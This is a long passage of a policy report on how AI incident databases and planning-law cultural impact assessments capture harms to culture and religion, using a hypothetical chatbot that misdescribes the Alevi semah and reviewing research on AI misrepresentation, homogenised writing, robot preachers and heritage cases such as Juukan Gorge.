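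One record in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents shows how a broad definition can still produce a narrow entry. *AI-Generated Indigenous Avatar Sparks Outcry Over Cultural Appropriation* (2026) concerns "Jarren", an Aboriginal-looking wildlife expert generated with AI. A South African content creator in New Zealand made him for the "Bush Legend" social media accounts. The accounts attracted hundreds of thousands of followers. Critics called the avatar digital blackface and objected that no Aboriginal community had consented to it.

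The monitor's AI-generated explanation attributes "cultural harm" to the avatar and gives harm to communities as a reason for calling it an incident. But the record lists the harm types as reputational, psychological, and human or fundamental rights, and the affected stakeholders as "Other". The cultural harm had been reported and accepted, and was lost only when the software assigned categories, so a researcher who counted incidents by harm type would miss it.

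The monitor's other rules may also disadvantage small communities. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model generates the harm type, severity and stakeholders, and when articles about an event disagree, the most common classification determines whether it is an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) explains that the monitor uses reputable media outlets selected by web traffic. A newspaper for Alevis would probably have too few readers to qualify. The OECD plans to accept outside submissions, which could help.

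Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, ran into a similar problem with harms to workers. Searching the OECD's monitor by its label for workers returned 600 incidents in the United States. The AI Incident Database had no such filter, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents by keyword and sorted the results by hand, which left 57. The two figures are not comparable because the searches covered different places and periods, but the hand sorting shows how much work a missing label creates. Without a label for religious practice, someone counting harms to it might have to read every article that mentioned a ceremony.

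### Twenty thousand answers and no incident

Suppose the supplier sells the council's chatbot to two hundred cities, and in each city two people a week ask what the semah is. The chatbot would then wrongly describe it as a folk dance about 20,800 times a year, and most of the people who ask would believe it. A few Alevis notice and complain to their own councils, but no journalist writes about one wrong sentence and nobody submits a report, so the database records no incident.

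If a newspaper did cover the problem, the database's editors could file all the answers as one incident and its variants, Paeth and colleagues' term for repetitions with the same cause, system and kind of harm. An annotator would then have to link the harm directly to the chatbot. CSET requires that the harm would not have happened without the AI system's behaviour, but festival organisers could also have found the folk-dance description on a tourism website. Even if the annotator accepted the link, they would probably categorise the harm as misinformation, so the record would show a false statement about a dance but not the loss of a rite.

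Rating severity one incident at a time can also hide harm that accumulates. Suppose each of the year's 20,800 answers does a ten-thousandth of the damage needed to reach the level above Negligible. Together, they do about twice the damage needed. But someone who rates them individually will mark each as Negligible, and the totals will show no harm above that level. The MIT initiative warns that its scale rates individual incidents and so misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

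Small distortions are easier to report when they are all in one public place. In *How AI is creating a new form of tech colonialism*, Stasiuk and McMullan discuss a *National Indigenous Times* report on AI-generated stock images that Adobe hosted. The images were presented as showing "Indigenous Australians" but did not resemble Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. A journalist could look through those images on a website, but cannot see the answers a chatbot gives in private conversations.

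### The case for observable events

There are good reasons to limit incident databases to observable events. Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and less about intangible harms. In one case, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might call that an inconvenience, while others might say it distressed the referee or the fans. If such judgements vary with the annotator, the total may rise only because different people are doing the coding. Observable harms are also easier to compare across databases.

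Specific records also suit the AI Incident Database's purpose, which is to make similar incidents less likely. A developer can act on a record that a chatbot described the semah, an Alevi act of worship, as a folk dance, but not on a record that Alevi culture is declining. A vague category would also be open to organised campaigns, since anyone can submit reports. Members of a religious majority could submit thousands of reports of being offended, and a government could then cite the total as proof of harm.

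These arguments support leaving out slow changes that nobody can tie to an event, but they are much weaker reasons for having no category for culture, because some cultural harms involve observable events. The avatar had a creator, social media accounts and an audience, and the hall owner refused a particular booking. The database's editors already define incidents by alleged harm, so annotators could add a label for incidents in which a community alleges damage to its culture, and record the allegation without ruling on it.

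Limiting a database in this way is also safe only if readers do not mistake its totals for a measure of all harm. In an earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reported just one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage. Few people would conclude that AI does almost no environmental damage, because electricity meters provide separate evidence of how much power data centres use. No similar measurement exists for the meaning of a rite, so a policymaker who sees no incidents may assume that there is no harm. The MIT initiative could reduce this risk by separating "no harm reported" from "negligible". Council staff who find no past cases like the semah should record the likelihood of such harm as unknown instead of low.

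## Evidence that AI systems affect identity, belief and shared practice

When incident databases have no records of harms like the one to the semah, council staff can use experiments, interviews and surveys. Researchers measure three things. The first is whether an AI system's output is distorted, as when a chatbot calls the semah a folk dance. The second is whether users change, for example if a young Alevi who reads that answer starts to describe the semah the same way. The third is whether a community loses something, such as people who can teach the semah as worship. Each needs its own evidence, because a false answer doesn't change users if nobody believes it, and many people can change their wording without their community losing its rite.

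There is more evidence of distorted AI output than of effects on people or communities. Randomised experiments show that AI can change how people write, how much they give to a temple and whether they believe a conspiracy theory. Loss to a community is much harder to show. The largest relevant studies are correlational and concern religious decline in general rather than harm to a particular group.

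### Misrepresentation of a culture or faith

*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed count of cultural errors in AI-written stories about India. The researchers first asked 24 people to mark whatever seemed wrong in GPT-4's stories about their home regions, then sorted the complaints into seven categories. Some complaints were about plain mistakes, such as a wedding guest wearing jewellery that only the bride and groom wear. Others were about clichés, such as filter coffee brewing in every South Indian kitchen. These can be accurate and still read as if an outsider had written them.

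The researchers then had six models write 540 stories. Each of 108 annotators, from 71 cities, towns and villages, read five stories set in their own place, in English or an Indian language they spoke natively. The annotators found misrepresentations in 88% of the stories, at an average of 5.4 per story. Stories in the languages with the least training text had about four times as many misrepresentations as stories in English, and stories set in small towns had more than those set in big cities.

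The 88% figure overstates the cultural harm. The categories include spelling mistakes and lapses of logic, such as a conductor who sells tickets on a school bus, and language errors account for much of the increase outside English. In the English stories, errors about culture averaged 0.8 per story. Each story was read by only one annotator, who knew that the task was to find errors. Nobody annotated human-written stories for comparison, and a novelist from Delhi might also get details of a village in Manipur wrong. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

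Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors per story but also mentioned the fewest culturally specific things, 46 on average compared with 87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A supplier could therefore lower its error count by making its chatbot vaguer about Alevis. When Bhagat and colleagues turned the annotators' corrections into quiz questions, the models answered 77% of the English ones correctly, and they did about as well on questions based on their own mistakes. Council staff therefore can't tell from a chatbot's high score on a quiz about Alevism how it will describe the semah when a teacher asks for a lesson plan.

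Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, distinguish simplification, where a model gives a one-sided picture of a culture, from omission, where it leaves the culture out. To study simplification, they generated 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities and had crowd workers record the themes. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture most often were Western, while nine of the ten whose descriptions mentioned it least were African or Asian. To study omission, they asked for travel recommendations based on interests such as art, museums and spirituality. The 280 answers included no city from eight of the world's 22 sub-regions, among them Central, Western and Eastern Africa. London was the only city recommended in Northern Europe, and Southern Asia appeared mostly when the traveller wanted spiritual experiences.

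It is hard to say how much of this is erasure, because nobody has settled what a fair share would be. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, a 2026 analysis of how researchers use the term, points out that Qadri and colleagues identify omission by ranking places or by applying a threshold of about 10% of answers. With an even spread, each sub-region would have appeared in roughly 11% of answers. But an even spread would be odd too, because Southern Asia has about two billion people and Polynesia has fewer than a million. The method also uses cities as rough substitutes for cultures, so it would miss Alevis, who have no city of their own.

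*Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (Das, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 practising Hindus from Bangladesh. One man had seen an AI image of the god Rama with very pale skin, although the Ramayana, the epic about his life, describes him as dark. A woman who asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, got an answer about Rama. Another man asked for pictures of different castes and got a Brahmin in a kind of turban he had never seen a Brahmin wear in Bangladesh. A fourth interviewee thought that AI favoured traditions centred on gods in human form over those that regard the ultimate reality as formless.

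The last complaint resembles the Alevis' problem, because a chatbot that takes one side of a disagreement within a faith can appear neutral. But the study interviewed only 15 people, recruited partly through personal networks and Facebook groups, so it cannot show how common the errors are. The interviewees fear that believers will come to accept the altered images as authentic, but the study did not test this prediction.

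### Homogenisation of users' own writing

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested for change in users. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through an online platform for paid studies. Each participant wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and the fourth was a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to write without AI suggestions and others to write with autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

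| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts (maximum 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a classifier correctly identified the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, for the email alone | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indian participants who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |

The AI suggestions made everyone's writing more alike, but the Indian writers' texts shifted more. When only the Indian writers had AI, their texts moved 0.22 standard deviations towards unaided American writing, while American texts moved 0.12 towards unaided Indian writing when only the Americans had it. Both shifts are small. The email result is more striking because a request for leave doesn't mention foods or holidays that would reveal the writer's culture, so the style itself must have changed.

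The essays about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, most resemble the case of the semah. Indians writing without AI often described worship, such as praying to the goddess Lakshmi with their families. Those writing with AI tended to mention lights, sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which are accurate details but make Diwali sound more like a party than a religious festival.

Agarwal and colleagues give good evidence that AI changes the text people produce, but their experiment has limits. The similarity test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent although they came from only 118 people, which overstates its statistical certainty. The difference in public figures comes from 24 people in one group and 36 in the other, too few to show a change in taste. Most of the Indian participants had degrees and all used an English-language platform, so they may not resemble other Indians. Above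 all, about half of the Indian participants' text came directly from the AI. These participants had AI suggestions throughout, so nobody knows whether they would have kept the new style without them.

An earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues found that people who wrote with an opinionated language model moved towards its opinions, so writing with AI can affect a writer's views as well as the text. There is also evidence of resistance, since participants in the autocomplete experiment accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw. The suggestions clearly benefited them too, as Indians finished each text 35% faster with AI and Americans 30% faster, although Indians had to accept more suggestions to achieve this.

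AI tools such as Te Hiku Media's Māori speech recognition may also help people use a language that they are losing. To record language revival as a benefit, an assessor would need to know whether more people speak the language, or speak it better, because of the tool. A tool could also teach errors. In the Indian story study, Telugu was among the languages with the most errors despite having more than 80 million speakers, and Zazaki has far fewer speakers and much less text to train on. An Alevi teenager who practised Zazaki with the council's chatbot might learn mistakes that only a grandparent could correct. She might still be better off if she had nobody else to practise with.

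### Simulated religious authority

Some AI systems speak as sacred figures. One man in the Hindu study used to joke with friends about invented quotations from the *Gita*, a Hindu scripture, that people posted on Instagram. He now sees AI videos in which the god Krishna speaks such lines in a realistic voice, and he feels uncomfortable laughing because he seems to be laughing at the deity. Another man described Facebook videos in which the goddess Lakshmi threatens viewers with years of bad luck if they do not share the videos.

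In Feinberg's terms, the first man reports something like profound offence. The second describes something closer to harm, because the videos' makers use believers' fear to get them to do something they otherwise would not. But Das and colleagues did not measure how many people share the videos or whether anyone's devotion changed.

The same interviews contain some of the best evidence of benefit. A woman who had never studied scripture closely asks AI for verses about stress at work. A non-Brahmin man, forbidden by caste rules to touch certain scriptures, asks AI what they contain and calls this a "loophole". For him, the chatbot gave access to more of his own religion, though he doubted that its answers were accurate. A defender of the caste rules might record his questions as damage to a sacred order.

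*In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) states that millions of people have used chatbots presented as spiritual guides or even deities, though such wide use does not show dependence. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, a 2026 analysis of online posts, quotes a Christian who worried about starting to "turn to ChatGPT more than to God". The post describes a change in practice as the believer experienced it, but people who post about a problem are not typical users, and this one was questioning the change. Participants in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) feared that AI would disturb the calm of prayer or make it feel less authentic, but they were mostly describing what they expected to happen.

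### Steering and changes of belief

A chatbot that doesn't pose as a god or a priest can still influence belief, as in the case of the teenager steered towards the majority's doctrine. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models for such steering. In each test, a simulated lifelong member of one religion felt drawn to another and asked for the model's thoughts. The tests covered every pairing of 14 religious positions, in both directions. Another model rated the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). On a sample of 28 answers, its ratings closely matched those of six people.

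No model openly urged anyone to convert, but all of them treated some faiths more favourably than others. On average they supported joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths more than leaving them, and did the opposite for atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. The researchers do not call this bias, since some religions do not accept converts and a model may be right to mention it. In a related faith benchmark, people considered religion relevant to answers about grief 59% of the time, but models mentioned it 16% of the time, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026).

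These findings describe the AI systems' output and cannot show whether anyone's faith changed, because the users were simulated. They also provide little evidence about Alevis, since the only Muslims in the conversion study were Sunni and Shiite.

Research on conspiracy theories provides evidence that chatbots can change beliefs. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people talked to an AI model that used facts to argue against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The conversations weakened conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes two further experiments on why such dialogues work. In one, some participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The other included a control group who chatted about an unrelated topic, to check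 that the conversations themselves had caused the change.

Religious belief may respond to AI differently from belief in conspiracy theories. An AI can refute a claim about a faked moon landing with photographs and records, but no such evidence will settle whether the semah is worship. Believers also have families, congregations and habits that support their faith, while many conspiracy theorists rely only on a website. But a doubting teenager may be easier to persuade than a committed conspiracy theorist, because he came to the chatbot looking for guidance. To find out, researchers would need to assign doubters at random to a slanted or an even-handed chatbot and ask about their faith months later. An ethics committee might well refuse to approve the study, since it would expose some participants to the influence that the researchers suspect is harmful.

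### Taking cultural material without consent

When a company is accused of taking a community's designs, songs or stories without consent, records of what the developer collected, who owned it and whether the owners agreed are more relevant evidence than experiments.

*Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes a project meant to give artists more control. In nine workshops, more than 200 artists and cultural practitioners adapted commercial image models using image collections they had put together. They raised concerns about consent, ownership and extraction. Participants in a London workshop could choose whether their collections would be available for training future models. But companies had already trained the underlying models on data that participants could not inspect, so someone who withheld their own work still could not know whether the models had learned from similar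 work by others in their community.

The workshops also produced benefits. Standard models had generated generic Indian palaces when asked for Mughal miniatures, a style of detailed court painting. Participants used their adapted models to make miniatures of women protesting in New Delhi and riding bicycles, changing the tradition on their own terms. This account comes from the project's organisers, one of whom works for the company that built the tools, and they did not measure any effect on the communities whose art the participants drew on. Workshop volunteers are also in a very different position from people whose work a company has taken without asking.

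Whether the taking also causes a setback depends on the material. If the council's supplier trained its chatbot on ritual songs that Alevi elders keep from outsiders, the loss would be immediate, because the songs' secrecy was part of their meaning and nobody can restore it. If the supplier used songs that Alevis had already put online, using them without consent could still be a wrong, but staff would need separate evidence of a loss, such as a fall in musicians' bookings.

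### Displacement of preaching, translation and storytelling

The clearest experiments on displacement concern preaching. Jackson, Yam and colleagues, in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, began at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar gives sermons. They surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human priest, paid each of them 1,000 yen (about $8), and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Of those who had heard the priest, 80% donated, compared with 68% of those who had heard the robot. Visitors also rated the priest as more credible, giving him 3.5 on a five-point scale and the robot 3.1.

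The visitors were not randomly assigned, and the two groups differed from the start. Only 39% of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62% of the priest's. The donation gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but Mindar and the priest had also given different sermons.

The researchers dealt with both problems in a Taoist temple in Singapore, where 239 visitors heard the same sermon from either a robot or a human. Those who heard the robot gave about 27% less and were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple. This is good evidence that the messenger matters, but it is weaker than the number of visitors suggests because the researchers randomised days rather than people, over only two weeks. If attendance on a few days was unusual for some other reason, that could explain part of the difference.

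In a third study, which did not use a robot, 274 American Christians read a sermon online, and those told that an AI program had written it found it less credible (Medical Xpress, 2023). Jackson and colleagues suggest that believers look for sacrifices, such as fasting or celibacy, as signs that a preacher really holds the faith, and that a machine can't show these signs because it has nothing to sacrifice.

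Both supporters and opponents of counting these harms can cite this result. If a temple replaces its priests with machines to save money, its members' commitment may fall. But worshippers who find machines unconvincing may also reject them before human preachers disappear. Alevis, for example, might refuse to attend a cem led by a machine. The temple studies measured only what people did on the day of a single visit, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot say whether visitors later prayed less or left the religion.

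People may be less likely to notice AI replacing a person in translation and storytelling, where there is no visible robot. One of the Hindu interviewees pointed out that a Sanskrit word can have several layers of meaning, and that AI often picks one and presents it as definitive. Another worried that people who used to ask a scholar or compare several books now type a question and accept the answer. A third enjoyed a channel where a person tells stories from scripture and AI only illustrates them, because the pictures made the stories easier to remember. An Alevi grandmother could also use AI to illustrate her stories, but if a bedtime app told them for her, she would lose an occasion to pass them on.

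### Loss to a community

*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) looked for effects on whole populations by comparing the number of industrial robots in 68 countries with surveys of more than two million people between 2006 and 2019. In countries with many robots, the share of people who called religion an important part of daily life fell by about 3% per decade, while in countries with few robots it barely changed. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for wealth, population, phones and electricity, and they found a similar one across 110 American metropolitan areas.

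They also followed tens of thousands of individual New Zealanders. Those whose jobs involved considerably more programming than average had 45% lower odds of believing in God. When the researchers compared the same people at different times, the odds were only about 2% lower. The researchers also followed 238 mostly Muslim employees for three weeks at an Indonesian factory that was introducing AI. Employees with more exposure to AI later reported that religion had mattered less to them. This held after the researchers adjusted for how religious the employees had been at the start.

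These findings are weak evidence about chatbots. Industrial robots do not discuss religion with people, as chatbots can, and programming is only a proxy for exposure to AI. The country data also end before ChatGPT appeared. Places that install robots differ from other places in many ways, and statistical adjustments cannot account for all of them. The researchers also ran one randomised experiment, in which 1,400 people read about advances in either AI or other sciences. Those who read about AI reported less religious conviction, but the effect was immediate, and a lower answer on a questionnaire does not necessarily mean that someone has lost their faith.

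Even a proven link between AI and religious decline would not show whether a community had suffered a loss. A person who leaves a religion after thinking it over has exercised a freedom, though those who stay may have fewer people to worship with. A community can also lose a practice while its members remain devout. The survey results would not change if every Alevi in the city still called religion an important part of daily life but their children knew the semah only from gym class.

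## How heritage and cultural impact assessments work in planning law

For decades, planners have had to judge what a community would lose when a mine or road threatens a sacred place. Council staff assessing AI systems could borrow their procedures, but not a ready-made scale for measuring the loss. In *Cultural impact assessment*, Partal and Dunphy (2016) reviewed the practice around the world and found that assessors had used it mostly since 2002, to study how development affects Indigenous communities. Local governments were interested but had rarely adopted it. The review found only two developed tools for measuring cultural impact, one for Indigenous settings and one for cities.

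INCD, a network of artists and cultural groups, made an early attempt at a general method in its *Framework for Cultural Impact Assessment* (2004), which grew out of a meeting in Cape Town in October 2002. The network wanted development agencies and private companies to meet their obligations to the communities their projects affect. Most procedures in use today are narrower and belong to particular laws or treaties.

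### World Heritage sites

Under the World Heritage Convention of 1972, a committee of states lists places that matter to humanity as a whole and records why each one matters. Assessors work from that record. The current method, set out in UNESCO's *Guidance and Toolkit for Impact Assessments in a World Heritage Context* (2022), starts with the site's values and its attributes, which are the features that carry those values. An attribute can be a wall, the view of a dome from across a river, or pilgrims' continued use of a shrine. The assessors predict what a project would do to each attribute, look for less harmful alternatives and report to the authorities. ICCROM, which helped develop the method, says on its page *Guidance and Toolkit for Impact Assessment* that they should do this before anyone decides to go ahead with the project.

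An earlier manual, published in 2011 by ICOMOS, an association of heritage professionals, rated effects on a grid. Assessors graded the value of the heritage from negligible to very high, and the change to it from none to major. A major change was rated as a very large effect if the heritage had very high value, but as a slight or moderate one if it had low value. ICOMOS put intangible heritage of local significance in the low grade. An assessor who considered only the semah danced by four thousand Alevis in one city would therefore rate its complete loss as slight or moderate. Another assessor might notice that the semah is on a UNESCO list, grade its value as very high and rate the same loss as very large.

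Historic England's *UNESCO Guidance and Toolkit for Impact Assessments in a World Heritage Context* (2022) explains that the 2022 guidance replaced this manual. The new guidance does not use the grid. Assessors instead describe the size of each change, how long it would last and whether it could be reversed, so a low grade for local heritage no longer automatically reduces the result.

States keep control of planning, so the World Heritage Committee's main sanction is to remove a site from the World Heritage List. It removed Dresden's Elbe Valley in 2009, after the city went ahead with a bridge the committee had objected to. Individuals can also complain to UNESCO, but it cannot order a government to stop an industrial project. A woman who has long fought to protect the Murujuga rock art in Western Australia complained in July 2026, according to NITV's *Government accused of breaching World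 Heritage Conventions in handling of sacred rock art* (2026).

### Heritage that the community identifies

UNESCO's 2003 convention on intangible cultural heritage covers living practices, knowledge and expressions that communities recognise as part of their own heritage, whether or not outside experts find them old, beautiful or unique. States that join must draw up inventories with the communities' participation, and they can nominate practices for international lists. Turkey nominated the semah, which UNESCO listed in 2010 as a ritual of the Alevis and the closely related Bektashis. Council staff therefore already have a public record that contradicts the chatbot's description of the semah as a folk dance.

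The convention does not require anyone to assess a project before it starts. The ethical principles that its governing committee endorsed in 2015 come closer to such a requirement. Under these principles, communities should have a significant role in deciding what threatens their heritage, and the threats include misrepresentation, commodification and loss of context. An Alevi association could use this list to explain what is wrong with booking the semah as festival entertainment. But the principles do not bind a city council or a software supplier.

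States also control the nominations, and a government can honour a practice without treating the faith behind it equally. In 2016, six years after the listing, the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had discriminated against Alevis by refusing them the public religious services it provides to Sunnis. Listing a rite may encourage people to see it as folklore, because outsiders often learn about it from a stage performance.

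### The Akwé: Kon guidelines

The most detailed international model for full cultural impact assessment is the *Akwé: Kon* guidelines (2004), from the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity. The name is a Mohawk term meaning "everything in creation". The guidelines are voluntary and cover developments that could affect sacred sites, or lands and waters that Indigenous and local communities traditionally occupy or use.

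Cultural heritage impact assessments and cultural impact assessments are separate, though planners often merge them. A cultural heritage impact assessment covers physical remains such as buildings and burial grounds. A cultural impact assessment covers a way of life, including beliefs, language, customary law and social organisation, and the community may carry it out itself. If a builder dug beside an Alevi cem house without damaging it, a heritage assessment might show no harm, while a cultural assessment could still show that the noise made a ceremony impossible.

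The process follows the usual stages, from screening to monitoring, with additions that suit a community with little power:

- The developer and the community agree on how to record people's views, including on tape for those who cannot attend a meeting.
- The state and the community identify early what money, expertise and legal help the community needs to take part.
- Assessors respect customary rules about secret or sacred knowledge, and nobody discloses it without prior informed consent.
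- The community may have the option to accept or oppose the development.
- Mitigation can include not proceeding at all.

The third item matters for any assessment of belief because a community may have to reveal a secret rite to prove that a project threatens it, and revealing the rite is itself a loss. An assessor who follows the guidelines would accept a less complete file to keep the rite secret. The fourth item is weak because all of this remains subject to national law, and many states give communities a hearing but no power to refuse.

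### Section 106 in the United States

Section 106 of the US National Historic Preservation Act (1966) applies when a federal agency carries out, funds or licenses a project that could affect historic places. The agency first decides whom to consult, then marks out an "area of potential effects" and looks there for places that are on the National Register of Historic Places or qualify for it. If it finds that the project would diminish the qualities that make a place eligible, the effect is adverse, and the agency negotiates ways to avoid or reduce it. The agency must consult any tribe that attaches religious and cultural significance to an affected place, even if the tribe now lives far away.

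A place can qualify for the National Register of Historic Places because of what a living community believes or does there. The National Park Service's 1990 guidance calls these places traditional cultural properties. The beliefs or practices must be rooted in the community's history and help maintain its identity. Even a mountain with no buildings can qualify. The register lists only physical places and objects, so it could not list a dance such as the semah, but it might list an old cem house partly because the semah is performed there.

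The agency can complete these steps and still approve the project. In Arizona, the US Forest Service allowed a ski resort to make snow from treated sewage on the San Francisco Peaks, which the Navajo, the Hopi and other tribes hold sacred. The Forest Service had treated the peaks as a traditional cultural property and consulted the tribes. In 2008, a federal appeals court upheld the approval against a religious freedom claim, reasoning that the snow affected only the tribes' subjective spiritual experience. Assessors could record harm to the peaks' spiritual meaning, but the court gave that harm no legal force without physical damage or coercion.

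### Māori assessments in New Zealand

In New Zealand, cultural impact assessment became routine under the Resource Management Act 1991. A developer who wanted to discharge treated wastewater into a river, for example, would pay the Māori group with authority over the area to write a report. The group might explain that human waste would damage the river's *mauri*, or life force, even if the water met every chemical standard. Councils had to provide for Māori people's relationship with their ancestral lands, waters and sacred places as a matter of national importance, and could refuse consent. But the Act did not explicitly require a cultural impact assessment, and there was no standard scale for rating the effects.

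Parliament has now replaced that Act. The Planning Act 2026 and a separate Natural Environment Act received Royal assent on 29 September, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Planning Bill* (2026). Councils continue to process consents under the old Act during the transition, according to the New Zealand Government's *New planning laws receive Royal assent* (2026), so Māori groups can still submit assessments in those cases. The government intends the new system to be operating by 2030. It estimates that the number of consent and permit applications could fall by about 45%, or 15,000 to 22,000 at 2023/24 volumes, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand passes legislation for new resource management system* (2026).

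Fewer applications would mean fewer occasions for a cultural assessment. The government wants to settle large questions once, in regional plans, rather than project by project. This could help Māori groups that get a sacred place into a plan early, but planners cannot ask about a factory that nobody has proposed. Protecting a place may also become more expensive. According to the Ministry for the Environment's *Resource management reforms*, councils will have to provide relief when controls on private land, including those for sites of significance to Māori, pass a set threshold.

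Another change affects *Mana Whakahono ā Rohe*, agreements between councils and iwi (tribes) about how iwi take part in planning. There were eight when the government introduced the bills in late 2025, and councils and iwi then agreed or initiated several dozen more. In the New Zealand Government's *Better planning for growth and environment* (2026), ministers called this rapid increase a concern and announced that none of the agreements would carry over. Councils may sign new, narrower agreements instead.

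| Procedure | Who starts it | Who says what is valuable | Can it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Heritage assessment | The state or the developer | The World Heritage Committee, after a state's nomination | Not by itself, but the site may lose its listing |
| 2003 convention | Nobody has to assess a project | The community, though states make the nominations | No |
| Akwé: Kon | The developer or the government, if it chooses to follow the guidelines | The community, with the assessors | Only where national law allows it |
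| Section 106 | The federal agency | The agency and preservation officers, in consultation with tribes | No |
| Māori assessment under the 1991 Act | Usually the developer | The Māori group with authority over the area | Yes, if it persuades the council to refuse consent |

A legal duty to assess does not ensure that officials use the result. The Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments* found that governments generally carried out the assessments the law required, but that many of these assessments seemed to be a formality, came late or had little influence on policy.

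### The destruction of Juukan Gorge

On 24 May 2020, the mining company Rio Tinto set off explosives to extend an iron ore mine in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, devastating two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge. One shelter contained evidence of human occupation going back 46,000 years. Excavations had uncovered about 7,000 artefacts, including part of a 4,000-year-old belt of human hair with a genetic link to the gorge's traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP) peoples. Burchell Hayes, one of those owners, told a parliamentary inquiry that the spirits of relatives who have died, even recently, come to the gorge to rest. He said the disaster had left "a gaping hole" in the PKKP's ability to pass on their heritage.

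The blast was legal under Section 18 of the state's Aboriginal Heritage Act 1972, which allowed a minister to consent to the destruction of a heritage site after a specialist committee had considered the application. *Never Again* (2020), the interim report of the inquiry by the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia, found faults at almost every stage. Rio Tinto had four options for expanding the mine, and only one required destroying the shelters. It chose that one to reach more ore, and the inquiry found no evidence that it showed the PKKP the other three. State officials did not ask the PKKP for their views on the application, and the specialist committee missed the mistakes in it.

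The inquiry's final report, *A Way Forward* (Parliament of Australia, 2021), describes some of those mistakes. According to the PKKP, the form gave the ethnographic significance of the sites as "N/A" and omitted an archaeologist's recommendation about preserving one shelter. Rio Tinto had sent the draft to a regional body that represented the PKKP, although its agreement required it to send it to the PKKP's own corporation. The minister gave consent in December 2013. Archaeologists excavated the shelters the following year and realised how exceptional they were, but the law provided no way to reverse the decision. Because Rio Tinto had consent, it stopped marking the shelters as heritage sites in its mine planning system, so the staff who planned the blast more than six years later got no warning.

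Rio Tinto and the PKKP disagree about who knew what. Rio Tinto says its intention was clear from the beginning and that it openly discussed the impact several times without significant opposition. The PKKP say they understood the consent as a precaution against accidental damage, and that a mine manager told them in October 2019 that the shelters were safe. Rio Tinto denies that the manager said this. The PKKP were also afraid to object because of their contracts with the company, one of which ran to 740 pages. The contracts barred them from opposing Rio Tinto's projects, and from seeking federal protection for a site without the company's consent and 30 business days' notice.

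On 15 May 2020, the PKKP learned that Rio Tinto planned to blast in two days. The company postponed the blast but kept loading explosives. It also removed seven charges, which the PKKP believed was to protect the shelters. They found out only through the inquiry that the company was protecting three other sites it had no permission to damage. Their lawyer tried to reach the federal government about an emergency declaration, starting with the wrong minister's office, and then learned that the contract ruled one out.

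The inquiry blamed inadequate laws, restrictive contracts, Rio Tinto's corporate culture, a flawed consent process and failed communication. It recommended that the company pay for restitution and reconstruction, and that governments ban contract terms that stop traditional owners from using heritage law. Its findings suggest that a better rating scale would not have saved the shelters. Rio Tinto had paid for the research that established their importance, and for a documentary about them, but the people who understood what would be lost lacked the power to prevent it.

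Western Australia's Aboriginal Cultural Heritage Act 2021 was in force only from 1 July to 15 November 2023. Landowners and industry had complained that it was complicated and burdensome, according to Moray & Agnew's *Western Australia replaces the Aboriginal Cultural Heritage Act 2021*. The state then restored its 1972 Act with amendments. According to the Government of Western Australia, these give native title holders the same right as developers to seek a review of a Section 18 decision, and require landowners who have received consent to report new information about a site. Allens' *Repeal of the Aboriginal Cultural Heritage Act 2021* (2023) adds that the amendments prohibit certain gag clauses.

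These changes address several, but not all, of the failures at Juukan Gorge. Gilbert + Tobin's *Shifting sands* points out that the minister does not have to act if an Aboriginal group, rather than the landowner, reports the new information. The PKKP's heritage manager, Jordan Ralph, said traditional owners were "back to square one", as Dietsch reported in *The West Australian*.

### What carries over to AI

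The World Heritage idea of attributes would be easy to adapt. Alevis could list what makes the semah an act of worship, such as its place in the cem, the sacred songs that accompany it and the dancers' purpose in performing it. Staff could then check which of these the chatbot's answers include. A lesson plan might describe every dance step correctly but leave out all three. In keeping with the 2003 convention, Alevis should write the list, not the supplier.

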